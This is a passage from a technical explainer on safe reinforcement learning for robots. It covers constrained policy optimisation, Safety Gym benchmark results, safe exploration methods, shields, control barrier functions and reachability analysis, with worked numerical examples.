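Here ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's actions change the expected future cost. The bound applies after every update, whereas a Lagrangian method has no guarantee for any particular round. But the bound allows the cost to exceed d, and by a large amount with ordinary settings. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the extra term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound.

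The bound also depends on CPO solving the update problem exactly. In practice, the straight-line estimate ignores curvature, the two directions come from a limited sample, and the program solves for H only approximately. Hazra and colleagues attribute CPO's weak results to approximation errors and note that inverting H takes a lot of computation. Because of these errors, the theory can't guarantee that an update will stay within the limit, though they don't mean that every update will break it.

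### Sauté RL

Sauté RL (2022) targets the stricter requirement that the total cost stay within the limit on every episode. It adds the remaining budget z to the state. The budget starts at d and falls by the cost of each step, following the rule given earlier. The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least zero, and a large negative reward, −n, at every step once z is negative.

Suppose a robot starts with a risk budget of 25 and comes to a hazardous patch that takes five steps to cross, each using 1 unit of the budget. It can cross if it has 10 units left, but must go around if it has only 3. An ordinary policy can't tell these cases apart because the robot's position is the same in both. Adding the remaining budget to the state lets the policy distinguish them. The new problem is still an ordinary MDP, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. If training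 covers a range of starting budgets, the owner can choose a different budget for each trip without retraining.

If n were infinite, the optimal policy would stay within the budget with probability 1, provided some policy can. This would exclude Tetteh and Fleming's example policy, which meets its limit only on average. Any real program has to use a finite n, and a finite penalty discourages overspending but doesn't rule it out. Training also finds only an approximately optimal policy, and it doesn't prevent overspending while the agent is still learning what uses up the budget.

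A finite n matters most for harms that no policy can rule out. If a single crash would exceed the delivery robot's budget and end the trip, Sauté RL amounts to a plain crash penalty, and the owner must again choose its size. Sauté RL is better suited to limiting quantities that build up gradually, such as wear, emissions or time spent near a hazard, because the agent can observe how close it is to the limit and adjust its behavior.

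### Safety Gym in 2019

In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared the Lagrangian approach with CPO on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym. Each environment has one of three simulated robots (a point that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels or a four-legged robot called Doggo), one of three tasks (reach a goal, press a button or push a box) and one of two hazard densities. The layout changes every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

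Each step involving an unsafe contact or a hazardous area counted as 1 toward a limit of 25 per episode. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so 2.5% of steps could be unsafe on average. Ray and colleagues trained every method three times in each environment, with different random seeds. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million.

They added a Lagrangian penalty to TRPO and to *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a simpler method that also improves a policy in small steps. They then divided each score by that of unconstrained PPO. For violations, they first subtracted the limit, so 0 means a method met the limit and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as unconstrained PPO did.

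| Method | Return | Constraint violation | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

If PPO had a cost of 125, which is 100 above the limit of 25, a violation of 0.026 would correspond to a cost of about 28 and a violation of 0.593 to a cost of about 84.

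The Lagrangian methods eliminated about 97% to 98% of PPO's excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of its return. Some of that loss is unavoidable because PPO earned its return partly by driving through hazards, so a score of 1.0 is not a realistic target. Nobody knows the highest return a policy within the limit could earn in these environments.

Some of the lost return, however, came from robots that never learned the task. With the point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian achieved 0.565 of PPO's return with a violation of only 0.014. With Doggo, its return was 0.054 of PPO's, and PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.0. Unconstrained PPO did teach Doggo to walk, so the body was not too difficult to control. A robot that barely moves touches few hazards, so a low violation score can reflect either careful behaviour or a failure to learn. PPO-Lagrangian's return was also lower where hazards were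 denser, at 0.126 compared with 0.354 in the sparser environments.

CPO kept much more of the return, but it exceeded the limit in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it, so they rank CPO, with a return of 0.784, below PPO-Lagrangian, with 0.24. With the point robot, CPO matched PPO's return with about a third of PPO's excess cost, which is an improvement for anyone who treats the limit as a target. With Doggo, CPO's violation of 1.065 was higher than that of unconstrained PPO.

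Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to CPO's approximation errors and infer that their environments were harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. The results are consistent with the theory because its bound is loose enough to allow such violations. But they show that a guarantee at every update can be less useful in practice than a method that corrects itself after a violation.

The difference in memory may explain why. Suppose CPO calculates each update to bring the cost exactly to the limit of 25, but curvature makes the true cost 15 higher than predicted. CPO then measures a cost of 40 and calculates a reduction of 15, but the same error leaves the cost at 40. Under the same conditions, a Lagrangian multiplier keeps rising for as long as the measured cost stays above 25, because it keeps a running total of the excess. This running total causes oscillation, but it also lets the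 method correct a steady error.

The comparison is limited evidence about how well CPO works, because Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and left out a learned failure predictor that the original version used. In Tetteh and Fleming's later test, CPO had the opposite result, meeting the limit on average but earning little reward.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The problem that Safety Gym exposed persists. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) write in *SB-TRPO* that existing methods that learn without a model of the environment often fail to bring violations close to zero or become too conservative. Their method mixes the best update direction for reward with the best one for reducing cost. At each step, it chooses a mixture that achieves a fixed fraction of the possible cost reduction and uses the rest of the step for reward. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint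 Policy Optimization*, combine a penalty with a trust region and report better return and constraint satisfaction than their baselines on most tasks.

In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) move a policy toward the risk limit over several updates. Each update first calculates an improved policy, which is guaranteed to be closer to the set of policies within the limits but which a neural network may not be able to represent exactly. It then trains a network to copy that policy. If the limit were 25 and each update halved the excess, a policy at 65 would move to 45, then 35, then 30. They say this gradual approach improves stability early in training, before the policy has learned where the limits are. They prove that this class of methods converges to the safe set, and report that even the simplest version matches or beats highly tuned alternatives in challenging environments. How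 well the guarantee holds on a real robot depends on how accurately the network copies each improved policy.

Safer policies can also be harder to improve, because they produce fewer violations for a model to learn from. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang et al., 2026) addresses this by training a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the first, then correcting for the skewed data. Yang et al. report the lowest violations on the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with returns that are the best or competitive with those of other methods. Deliberate violations are harmless in a simulator, but they rule out the method for most learning on physical robots.

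Hao and colleagues provide the most detailed recent figures. Their method, CCPO, addresses the conflict between reward and safety within each update. Suppose a network has two parameters, the return rises fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the risk falls fastest in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Adding half of the second direction to the first gives (0.7, 0.4), which increases the risk. Adding twice the second direction gives (−0.2, 1.6), which reduces the return. CCPO removes from each direction the part that works against the other and averages what is left, which gives (0.32, 0.64). A small enough step in this direction raises the return and lowers the risk.

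They prove that every such update raises the return and lowers the risk if the directions are exact, the functions are smooth and the steps are small, but a real run can only estimate the directions. CCPO also pushes the risk towards its minimum instead of allowing it up to a chosen limit. That suits a harm people want to avoid entirely, but it wouldn't find the delivery robot's 9.1% mixture.

In the first test, a car had to brake before hitting an obstacle. The best possible solution is known, so Hao and colleagues could measure exactly how far each method fell short of it. They trained every method for 1,600 updates and tested it from 15 starting positions. CCPO stopped in time from all 15, and its penalty for effort, abrupt changes and speed averaged 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped every time, but its penalty averaged 39.44% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods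 each failed to stop in time from at least one position.

The second test used four Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a robot drives or walks to a goal. The table gives the average return and, in brackets, the episode violation rate, both measured across five seeds over the last tenth of training. FRI learns which states can remain safe, and PCRPO also adjusts conflicting directions.

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
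|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 23.7 (4.9%) | 28.6 (0.5%) | 25.1 (0.3%) | 13.9 (4.5%) |
| FRI | 18.1 (4.8%) | 30.7 (6.6%) | 10.1 (8.3%) | 25.9 (83.6%) |
| PCRPO | 22.0 (42.8%) | 24.9 (11.9%) | 8.8 (16.8%) | 15.2 (6.6%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 19.3 (46.5%) | 25.8 (48.5%) | 21.9 (3.3%) | 3.3 (17.6%) |
| CPO | 22.4 (50.2%) | 12.7 (46.9%) | 25.7 (4.8%) | 17.7 (26.1%) |

The trade-off has narrowed on the first three tasks. CCPO had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on all three, with far fewer violations. It also had the highest return of any constrained method in the comparison on PointGoal, and on DoggoGoal it came within 3% of CPO's return with about a sixteenth of its violation rate. PPO-Lagrangian earned a substantial return on DoggoGoal, after scoring zero across the Doggo environments in 2019. The environments and training differ, but this supports the view that part of the return lost in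 2019 was due to poor learning rather than the safety constraint.

RacecarGoal still has a steep trade-off between return and safety. The policy with the highest return had a violation rate of 83.6%, while CCPO had a rate of 4.5% but earned little more than half as much return. It isn't clear how much of the gap a better method could close.

The violation rates also somewhat overstate CCPO's advantage. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO limit only the average cost, so a rate of about 50% doesn't necessarily mean that either method missed its own target. None of the percentages can be compared with Safety Gym's violation scores. Hao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and results for the older methods vary widely between studies. A stronger test would give every method the same cost limit and tuning effort, on tasks as crowded with hazards as the harder half of Safety Gym.

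## Limiting harm while the agent is learning

The violation rates for CCPO and the methods compared with it cover only the last tenth of training, so they leave out anything the robots hit earlier. A robot learning on a real pavement can injure someone long before it learns a good policy. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports that, in a task where grass counts as unsafe, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best return.

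Limiting cost during training does not solve this, because most methods correct a policy only after measuring a violation. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe-learning methods on simulated robots in *CRAX* and called a policy safe if its average cost after training was below the limit. A method can pass that test no matter how often it broke the limit during training. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), violations became much rarer in the later stages of training, so a test of the finished policy would miss most of them.

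*Safe exploration* means keeping harm within its limit while the agent learns. In a CMDP, the agent's policy π_n in every episode n, including the first, must satisfy J_c(π_n) ≤ d.

### Why the agent needs to know something first

Suppose a robot has to cross a stream by one of two bridges. One is rotten, and the robot knows nothing about either. Until it steps on a bridge, it observes the same things whichever one is rotten, so its policy picks the left bridge with the same probability p in both cases. The robot falls with probability p if the left bridge is rotten and 1 − p if the right one is, so no policy can keep the risk below 50% in both cases. Waiting on the bank avoids this risk only if the robot already knows that the bank is safe.

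Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore call it "an impossible task" to guarantee that every visited state is safe without any prior knowledge. Guarantees become possible when the agent has some of the following:

- A safe place to start, which can be a set of safe states or a policy that already meets the limit. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, obtain such policies from past data or from a simulator.
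- A model of the dynamics with a known margin of error. A robot that needs 2 metres to stop, give or take half a metre, can brake at 2.5 metres.
- Smoothness. If danger changes gradually from place to place, a measurement here limits how dangerous the next spot can be.

Most methods combine a known safe policy with a smoothness assumption. The safe policy gives the agent a safe place to take its first measurements. The smoothness assumption lets it use those measurements as evidence about behavior it hasn't tried, so it can do more than repeat what it knows.

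### Widening the safe region

The agent can use smoothness by calculating an upper confidence bound on the danger at each spot, going only where the bound is within the limit, and recalculating the bounds after each measurement.

Suppose the delivery robot is exploring a straight path that slopes sideways, and it tips over if the tilt exceeds 20°. It predicts the tilt with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that fits a curve to a few measurements and gives a margin of error that grows with distance from them. Before measuring anything, the robot expects a tilt of 10° everywhere with a standard deviation of 10°, and it assumes that the tilt varies over distances of about 5 metres. Its upper bound, the predicted tilt plus two standard deviations, starts at 30° everywhere. This is above the limit, so somebody has to tell the robot that its starting point is safe.

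The robot then measures a tilt of exactly 4° at the start. At a distance of x metres, the upper bound becomes

U(x) = 10 + ρ (4 − 10) + 2 × 10 × √(1 − ρ²), with ρ = exp(−x²/50)

Here ρ is the correlation between the tilt at the start and the tilt at x. As x moves away from the start, ρ falls from near 1 to near 0, and the bound rises from near the measured 4° back toward 30°.

| Distance from start | Bound after measuring at 0 m | After also measuring 8° at 4 m | After also measuring 15° at 7 m |
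|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 19.4° | 8.0° | 8.0° |
| 7 m | 26.3° | 19.3° | 15.0° |
| 8 m | 27.5° | 22.6° | 18.5° |
| 9 m | 28.4° | 25.4° | 22.1° |

In whole metres, the first measurement certifies the path as far as 4 metres. The robot walks there and measures a tilt of 8°, which extends the safe region to 7 metres. At 7 metres it measures 15°, and the region grows by only one metre because the tilt is close to the limit. The robot stands only in places it has already certified.

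SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, follows the same pattern in environments with many states. It also uses a maximum slope, so if the tilt at one spot is at most 8° and changes by at most 3° per metre, every spot within 4 metres is within the 20° limit. SafeMDP visits the state with the least certain estimate among the safe states whose measurement might enlarge the safe region. It stops when the estimates for all of these states reach a chosen precision. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can reach safely, up to that precision.

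The proof assumes that the agent knows where each move leads and that the danger is as smooth as the designer supposed. If the tilt varied over 1 metre instead of 5, the first measurement would certify only the nearest 0.8 metres. A robot set to 5 metres would still walk 4 metres, and its first measurement would not reveal the mistake. With a margin of two standard deviations, the tilt at any one spot has about a 2% chance of exceeding the bound even if the model is right, so a guarantee for every spot throughout learning needs a wider margin.

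### Being able to return

A robot can get trapped in a level spot without ever tilting, for example if it rolls down a kerb that it can't climb back up. SafeMDP therefore lets the robot enter a new state only if it can get back to the previous safe region through states that SafeMDP has certified.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, made the ability to return their definition of safety. Most theories of exploration assume that an environment is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. A crashed helicopter shows how unrealistic that is. Moldovan and Abbeel allow only exploration policies that satisfy

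P(the agent can get back to its home state after a recall at time T) ≥ the safety level

where people choose the safety level, for example 0.98, and T is random. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

A single return policy has to work across the environments the agent considers possible. Suppose a pit has one exit, equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a robot that enters the pit and chooses the wrong side is trapped for good. An exit certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of taking it. A list of permitted actions is also not enough, because the risk depends on how often the agent repeats them. An action with a 1% chance of trapping the robot might be acceptable once but not a hundred times.

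Even deciding whether a policy with the required safety level exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. They tested it on a simulated rover, using height data from orbit for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. Each test lasted 15,000 time steps and was scored by how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain.

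| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a return requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some caution therefore improved exploration, but a stricter requirement reduced the area the rover could cover.

The same rule also forbids good actions that nobody can undo. A rover sent to sample the floor of a crater may have to go in without being able to get out. If a delivery robot's state includes the parcel it carries, the robot can never return to its home state after handing the parcel over. A designer can fix this by defining home as the depot, with or without a parcel. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework can also limit the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, which could include the crater floor. But then the designer has to know in advance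 which irreversible changes are acceptable, and a general rule about returning was attractive partly because it didn't require that knowledge.

The rule also allows harm that doesn't trap the agent. A robot that knocks over a pedestrian and then returns to its starting point satisfies the rule, so a designer still needs a separate cost function for injuries.

### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

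*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts from a whole policy known to be strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost c₀ is below the limit d. The gap between c₀ and d is how much expected cost the agent can add by experimenting.

Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, repeats these steps in every episode:

1. Estimate the reward, cost and results of each action from past episodes, with a margin of error proportional to 1/√N after N tries.
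2. Add a margin to the estimated reward, so that a little-tried action looks as good as it might plausibly be.
3. Add a margin to the estimated cost, so that the same action looks as dangerous as it might plausibly be.
4. Among all policies whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, run the one with the highest optimistic reward.

At first the margins are so wide that even the known policy can fail the pessimistic test, so the agent runs that policy until its pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d.

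The delivery robot can try something new without breaking its safety limit. Suppose it knows that staying parked carries no crash risk, and its average crash probability must not exceed 0.1%. It has never used a certain route, so it must pessimistically assume that a crash there is certain. It can still take the route on a random one in every 1,000 occasions, because its average crash probability is then at most 0.1%. It has a reason to do so because its reward estimates are optimistic, and the route might be excellent. By a standard rule of thumb, n trips without a crash put the crash risk below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The robot can therefore take the route on one occasion in 100 after 30 crash-free trips, one in ten after 300, and every time after 3,000. If the route is so slow that even an optimistic estimate of its reward is below the reward for staying parked, the robot stops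 trying it.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy their algorithm runs has an expected cost within the limit, where δ is a failure probability chosen in advance. The reward lost compared with the best policy within the limit grows roughly as

H³ / (d − c₀) × √(S³AK)

for K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. This leaves out logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with K. Because of the square root, four times as many episodes only double the total loss, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

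If a strictly safe policy with cost c₀ is known to exist, but the policy itself is unknown, the second algorithm adjusts a Lagrange multiplier and adds a safety margin that shrinks over time.

| Method | Safe policy known in advance? | Total violation over K episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier optimistic algorithms | No | can grow roughly as √K |
| OptPess-LP | Yes | zero, with high probability |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | No, only the cost of one | below a constant that doesn't depend on K |

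The "zero violation" guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits only expected cost, which averages over both the robot's random choice and the chance of a crash. The parked robot may be certain to crash on its first outing, and the guarantee still holds because it rarely makes that outing. The bounded result is weaker still because it adds up how far each episode's expected cost is above or below the limit, so ten cautious episodes can cancel ten dangerous ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this algorithm breaks the limit in its initial episodes. Both results also assume finitely many states and actions, which rules out most robots.

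Wendl and colleagues extend the approach to continuous movement. Their agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy. If the total reaches the limit, the agent switches to the safe policy immediately. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 10 so far, the agent can take an action with an estimated future cost of 12, but not one with 16. Their guarantee also concerns expected cost, and it holds with high probability in every episode if the dynamics are smooth and the model's error margins are right.

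### An experiment that counts the whole of training

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single worst-case estimate with many sampled models of the dynamics. Their algorithm, SBSRL, accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly tightened limit under every model. It also requires the policy to visit situations where the models' predictions are uncertain, until no safe policy would provide much more information.

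They measured the largest amount by which the cost exceeded the limit in any training episode, so that averaging would not hide a bad episode. The two tasks, both simulated, were swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, with five runs each. Two of the three ways of sampling models, including the one their proof covers, never exceeded the limit, and the third exceeded it slightly on the cart task. A version that enforced the limit only on the average prediction exceeded it on both tasks, which is good evidence that the other versions did better because they allowed for uncertainty.

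Vignola and colleagues then tried the method on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a pile of tyres. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and its limit allowed light contact. They trained the car for 75 episodes in each of three runs and report that it improved on its initial policy while staying within the limit throughout. The version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions.

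This test is weaker evidence than the simulations. The car used neural networks, to which the proof does not apply, and the published curves average the three runs. Even 225 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of up to about 1.3%. The count also excludes the 25,000 steps of data the car started with, which were recorded from a safe but mediocre policy. In further simulated tests, the starting data could come from an unsafe policy. A full account of harm during learning would include any harm done while collecting that data.

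### Slower learning and places the agent never visits

The parked robot example shows how slow safe exploration can be. Even if the robot never crashes, it needs about 24,000 occasions to complete 3,000 trips under the 0.1% limit, compared with 3,000 if it set out every time. The first three trips take about 3,000 occasions because the robot then has almost no evidence that the route is safe.

Learning is even slower when the starting policy is close to the limit. In Liu and colleagues' bound, halving the gap between c₀ and d doubles the main term for lost reward. Their bound on the length of the initial phase, when the agent only repeats its known policy, is proportional to H⁴S³A and also grows as the gap narrows. For ten steps, 100 states, four actions and a gap of 1, this gives 40 billion episodes before constants and logarithms. This is a worst case, and a real problem may need far fewer,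 but the proof alone doesn't guarantee that learning will finish in a useful time.

More data does not always help. Suppose the sloping path tilts by 22° at 10 metres, levels out by 14 metres and leads to a much shorter delivery route. The robot would be safe on the far side, but it can't get there without crossing the steep part, so it never learns that the shorter route exists. SafeMDP's guarantee of complete exploration covers only the states that the agent can reach safely. Similarly, Vignola and colleagues prove that SBSRL finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by gradual changes from its starting policies without leaving the safe set, but a better safe policy may lie outside that group.

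Whether such a gap is permanent depends on the kind of limit. An agent with a limit on average cost, like Liu and colleagues', can cross the steep part on a small, random share of trips and discover the route beyond it. A limit that applies at every step forbids even one crossing, so a person could instead carry the robot to the far side and certify a second starting point there.

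## Blocking dangerous actions before they are taken

Most safe-exploration methods build caution into the learning algorithm. A *shield* is a separate component between the policy and the environment, so it can work with many learning algorithms and stay in place after training. The shield itself provides the safety guarantee, so no proof about the policy is required.

At each step, the policy proposes an action, and the shield uses a model of the environment to check whether the agent can still stay safe after taking it. If so, the shield allows the action; otherwise, it substitutes a safer one. The check has to look ahead because harm can become unavoidable before it happens, as when the braking robot is 1.5 metres from the wall.

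*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two positions for a shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the policy choose any action and corrects only unsafe choices, so it also works with a finished policy that can't be retrained.

### A shield for an icy path

Suppose a robot has to cross four icy columns of a grid on a three-lane path beside a drop. At each step, the robot moves forward one column, and its policy determines whether it stays in its lane, moves one lane away from the drop or moves one lane towards it. With 10% probability, the robot slips one lane towards the drop instead. If it slips from the edge lane, it falls.

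The shield starts at the far end of the ice and works backwards. With one step left, only the edge lane carries any risk, which is 10%. With two steps left, a robot in the middle lane falls only if it slips twice, so its risk is 1%. In general, the lowest possible risk V in a state s is

V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V is 1 after a fall and 0 once the robot is off the ice. Each column of the table follows from the one to its right.

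| Lane | 4 steps left | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 10.9% | 10.9% | 10% | 10% |
| Middle | 1.18% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Far | 0.19% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose people accept a 2% chance of a fall per crossing, and the robot enters the ice in the middle lane. The shield calculates the risk of each action, assuming that the robot takes the safest actions afterwards:

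| Proposed action | Risk | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|
| Move away from the drop | 0.1 × 10.9% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.18% | pass |
| Keep the lane | 0.1 × 10.9% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.99% | pass |
| Move towards the drop | 10.9% | block |

### Keeping the total risk within the limit

Repeating this test at every step does not keep the total risk below 2%. If the robot keeps its lane on the first step, the test gives a risk of 1.99%, so the action passes. If it is still in the middle lane on the second step, keeping the lane again has a risk of 1.9%, which also passes. The total risk of this policy is 2.8%, because the 1.99% was calculated as if the robot would act cautiously after the first step, and the second test did not require it to.

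Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced shields that allow some risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that the usual versions judge each action separately, so they don't guarantee that the total risk stays within a limit. In their test on a power-management task with a 1% limit on the chance of failure, one such shield blocked nothing, and a reward-seeking agent had a 47.9% chance of failure.

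One possible fix is to track the total extra risk taken so far. On the icy path, the lowest possible risk is 1.18%, and the limit allows 0.82 percentage points more. Keeping the lane on the first step uses 0.81 of those points, so the shield then permits only the safest actions.

This repair can fail too. Suppose the robot first moves away from the drop, which adds no risk. It reaches the far lane 90% of the time and slips to the edge lane the other 10%. Under its policy, the robot might then move back towards the drop from the far lane, or keep its lane at the edge when it should move away. Either choice adds 0.81 points to the risk of the whole crossing.

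| Where the policy takes the extra risk | Total risk of a fall |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.18% |
| In the far lane only | 1.99% |
| In the edge lane only | 1.99% |
| In both | 2.80% |

The shield observes only the crossing that happens, so when the robot is in the far lane, the shield has no record of what the policy would have done in the edge lane. If it allows the extra risk in both lanes, some policies will exceed the limit, but if it refuses the risk in either lane, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can make every policy safe without interfering with some safe policies.

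When the limit is zero, a shield can do both, but only by blocking every action that has any chance of leading to harm. Heck and colleagues tested such a shield on a slippery 5-by-3 grid with a pit, and it allowed only 2% of the actions that a reward-seeking agent proposed.

Their alternative sets in advance which risks to allow. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then adds recorded actions one at a time, as long as the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. On the icy path, it might allow the risk in the far lane and then have to block the one in the edge lane. It has to add actions between episodes, because a shield that allowed new risks during a crossing could allow whichever one came up, and the total would again be 2.8%.

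On the grid with the pit, the agent had a 12.5% chance of falling without a shield. With a limit of 10%, the new shield reduced the risk to 10% and permitted about 20% of the agent's actions, compared with 97% when the limit was 20%. The method needs a lot of recorded behaviour, and on most of the test problems it took about 40,000 construction steps to approach its final level of permissiveness.

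### Shields from written rules

Alshiekh and colleagues build shields from rules in linear temporal logic. One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. In the logic, G means "always" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second:

- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)
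- G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), and the same with "open" and "close" exchanged

A program turns these rules into an *automaton*, a simple machine that tracks what the rules depend on, such as how long ago the valve moved. The program combines the automaton with an *abstraction*, a coarse model of everything the environment might do. In this abstraction, the inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1.

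The program then treats the problem as a game. The environment may do anything the abstraction allows, and the controller wins if it never breaks a rule. The program works backwards from the losing states to find the *winning region*, the set of states from which the controller can obey the rules whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a state in this region.

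The game for the water tank has 602 states, and computing the shield takes less than a second. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the rules, because an open valve can add 6 litres in three seconds, which would bring a tank at 94 litres to the forbidden level of 100. Similarly, the shield keeps the valve open at low levels until the tank holds 4 litres, since up to 3 litres can drain while the valve is closed.

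Because the game has no probabilities, the shield protects against the worst case even if it almost never happens. This works for a tank, but at the start of the icy path the controller would lose the game from every lane, because three slips in a row could take even a robot in the far lane over the drop.

### Control barrier functions

A robot's speed and position vary continuously, so a list of states is often a poor fit. *Control barrier functions* apply the same idea to such systems. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by a function h(x) that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. An action u is permitted if

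ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant unrelated to the discount factor. The condition then lets h shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as the robot nears the boundary, and not at all on the boundary.

If the proposed action breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one by solving

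minimise ½ ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

For a braking example, take the robot that slows by at most 1 metre per second every second. If its speed is v and the wall is d metres away, it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so a suitable barrier is

h = d − v²/2

When the robot accelerates at u, its distance from the wall changes at the rate −v and its speed at the rate u, so ḣ = −v − vu. While the robot is moving towards the wall, the condition becomes u ≤ γh/v − 1. The table uses γ = 1, a speed of 2 metres per second and a policy that proposes an acceleration of 0.5.

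| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 | 3 | passes 0.5 |
| 5 m | 3 | 0.5 | passes 0.5 |
| 3 m | 1 | −0.5 | brakes at half strength |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 | brakes at full strength |
| 1.5 m | −0.5 | −1.25 | cannot comply |

A lower γ makes the filter more cautious. With γ = 0.1, it starts braking when the robot is still more than 10 metres from the wall.

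The last row shows why the filter must act early. Ames and colleagues note that the condition pushes a system back towards the safe set if noise or modelling errors force it out. But this works only if the system has enough power to return, and at 1.5 metres the brakes are too weak.

Distance alone, h = d, would be a poor choice of barrier. Its rate of change is −v, which the acceleration does not affect immediately, so the condition would give no guidance on how hard to brake. Ames and colleagues describe how to build a better barrier from a fallback manoeuvre. The barrier is the smallest distance to the wall that the robot would reach if it started the manoeuvre now. For full braking, that distance is d − v²/2, the barrier used above.

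### The largest set that can stay safe

A barrier based on braking can be too restrictive for a robot that can also steer. At 1.5 metres, such a robot might still avoid the wall by turning, but the filter treats the collision as unavoidable. *Reachability analysis* is a method for finding the largest set of states from which at least one available manoeuvre can keep the robot safe.

It gives each state a value, which is the closest the robot would come to danger if it used the best possible controls:

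V(x) = max over controls of min over time of g(x(t))

Here g measures distance from danger and is negative inside the unsafe region. If V is positive, some sequence of controls avoids the danger. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) explains that extending the calculation over a long enough period gives the largest set that can be kept safe. For a robot that can only brake, this is the set where d is at least v²/2, so the robot's barrier was already the best available.

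The calculation can also allow for disturbances within known bounds, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains. If a wet floor can cut the robot's braking by up to half, the required stopping distance doubles to v² metres to cover the worst case.

The standard method requires too much computation when a system has many variables. It divides each variable's range into grid points and calculates a value for every combination. With 100 points per variable, two variables, such as position and speed, require 10,000 values, five require 10 billion and six require a trillion. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that these calculations are generally done in advance because they are too slow for a robot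 to repeat as its surroundings change.

### Learned filters on humanoid robots

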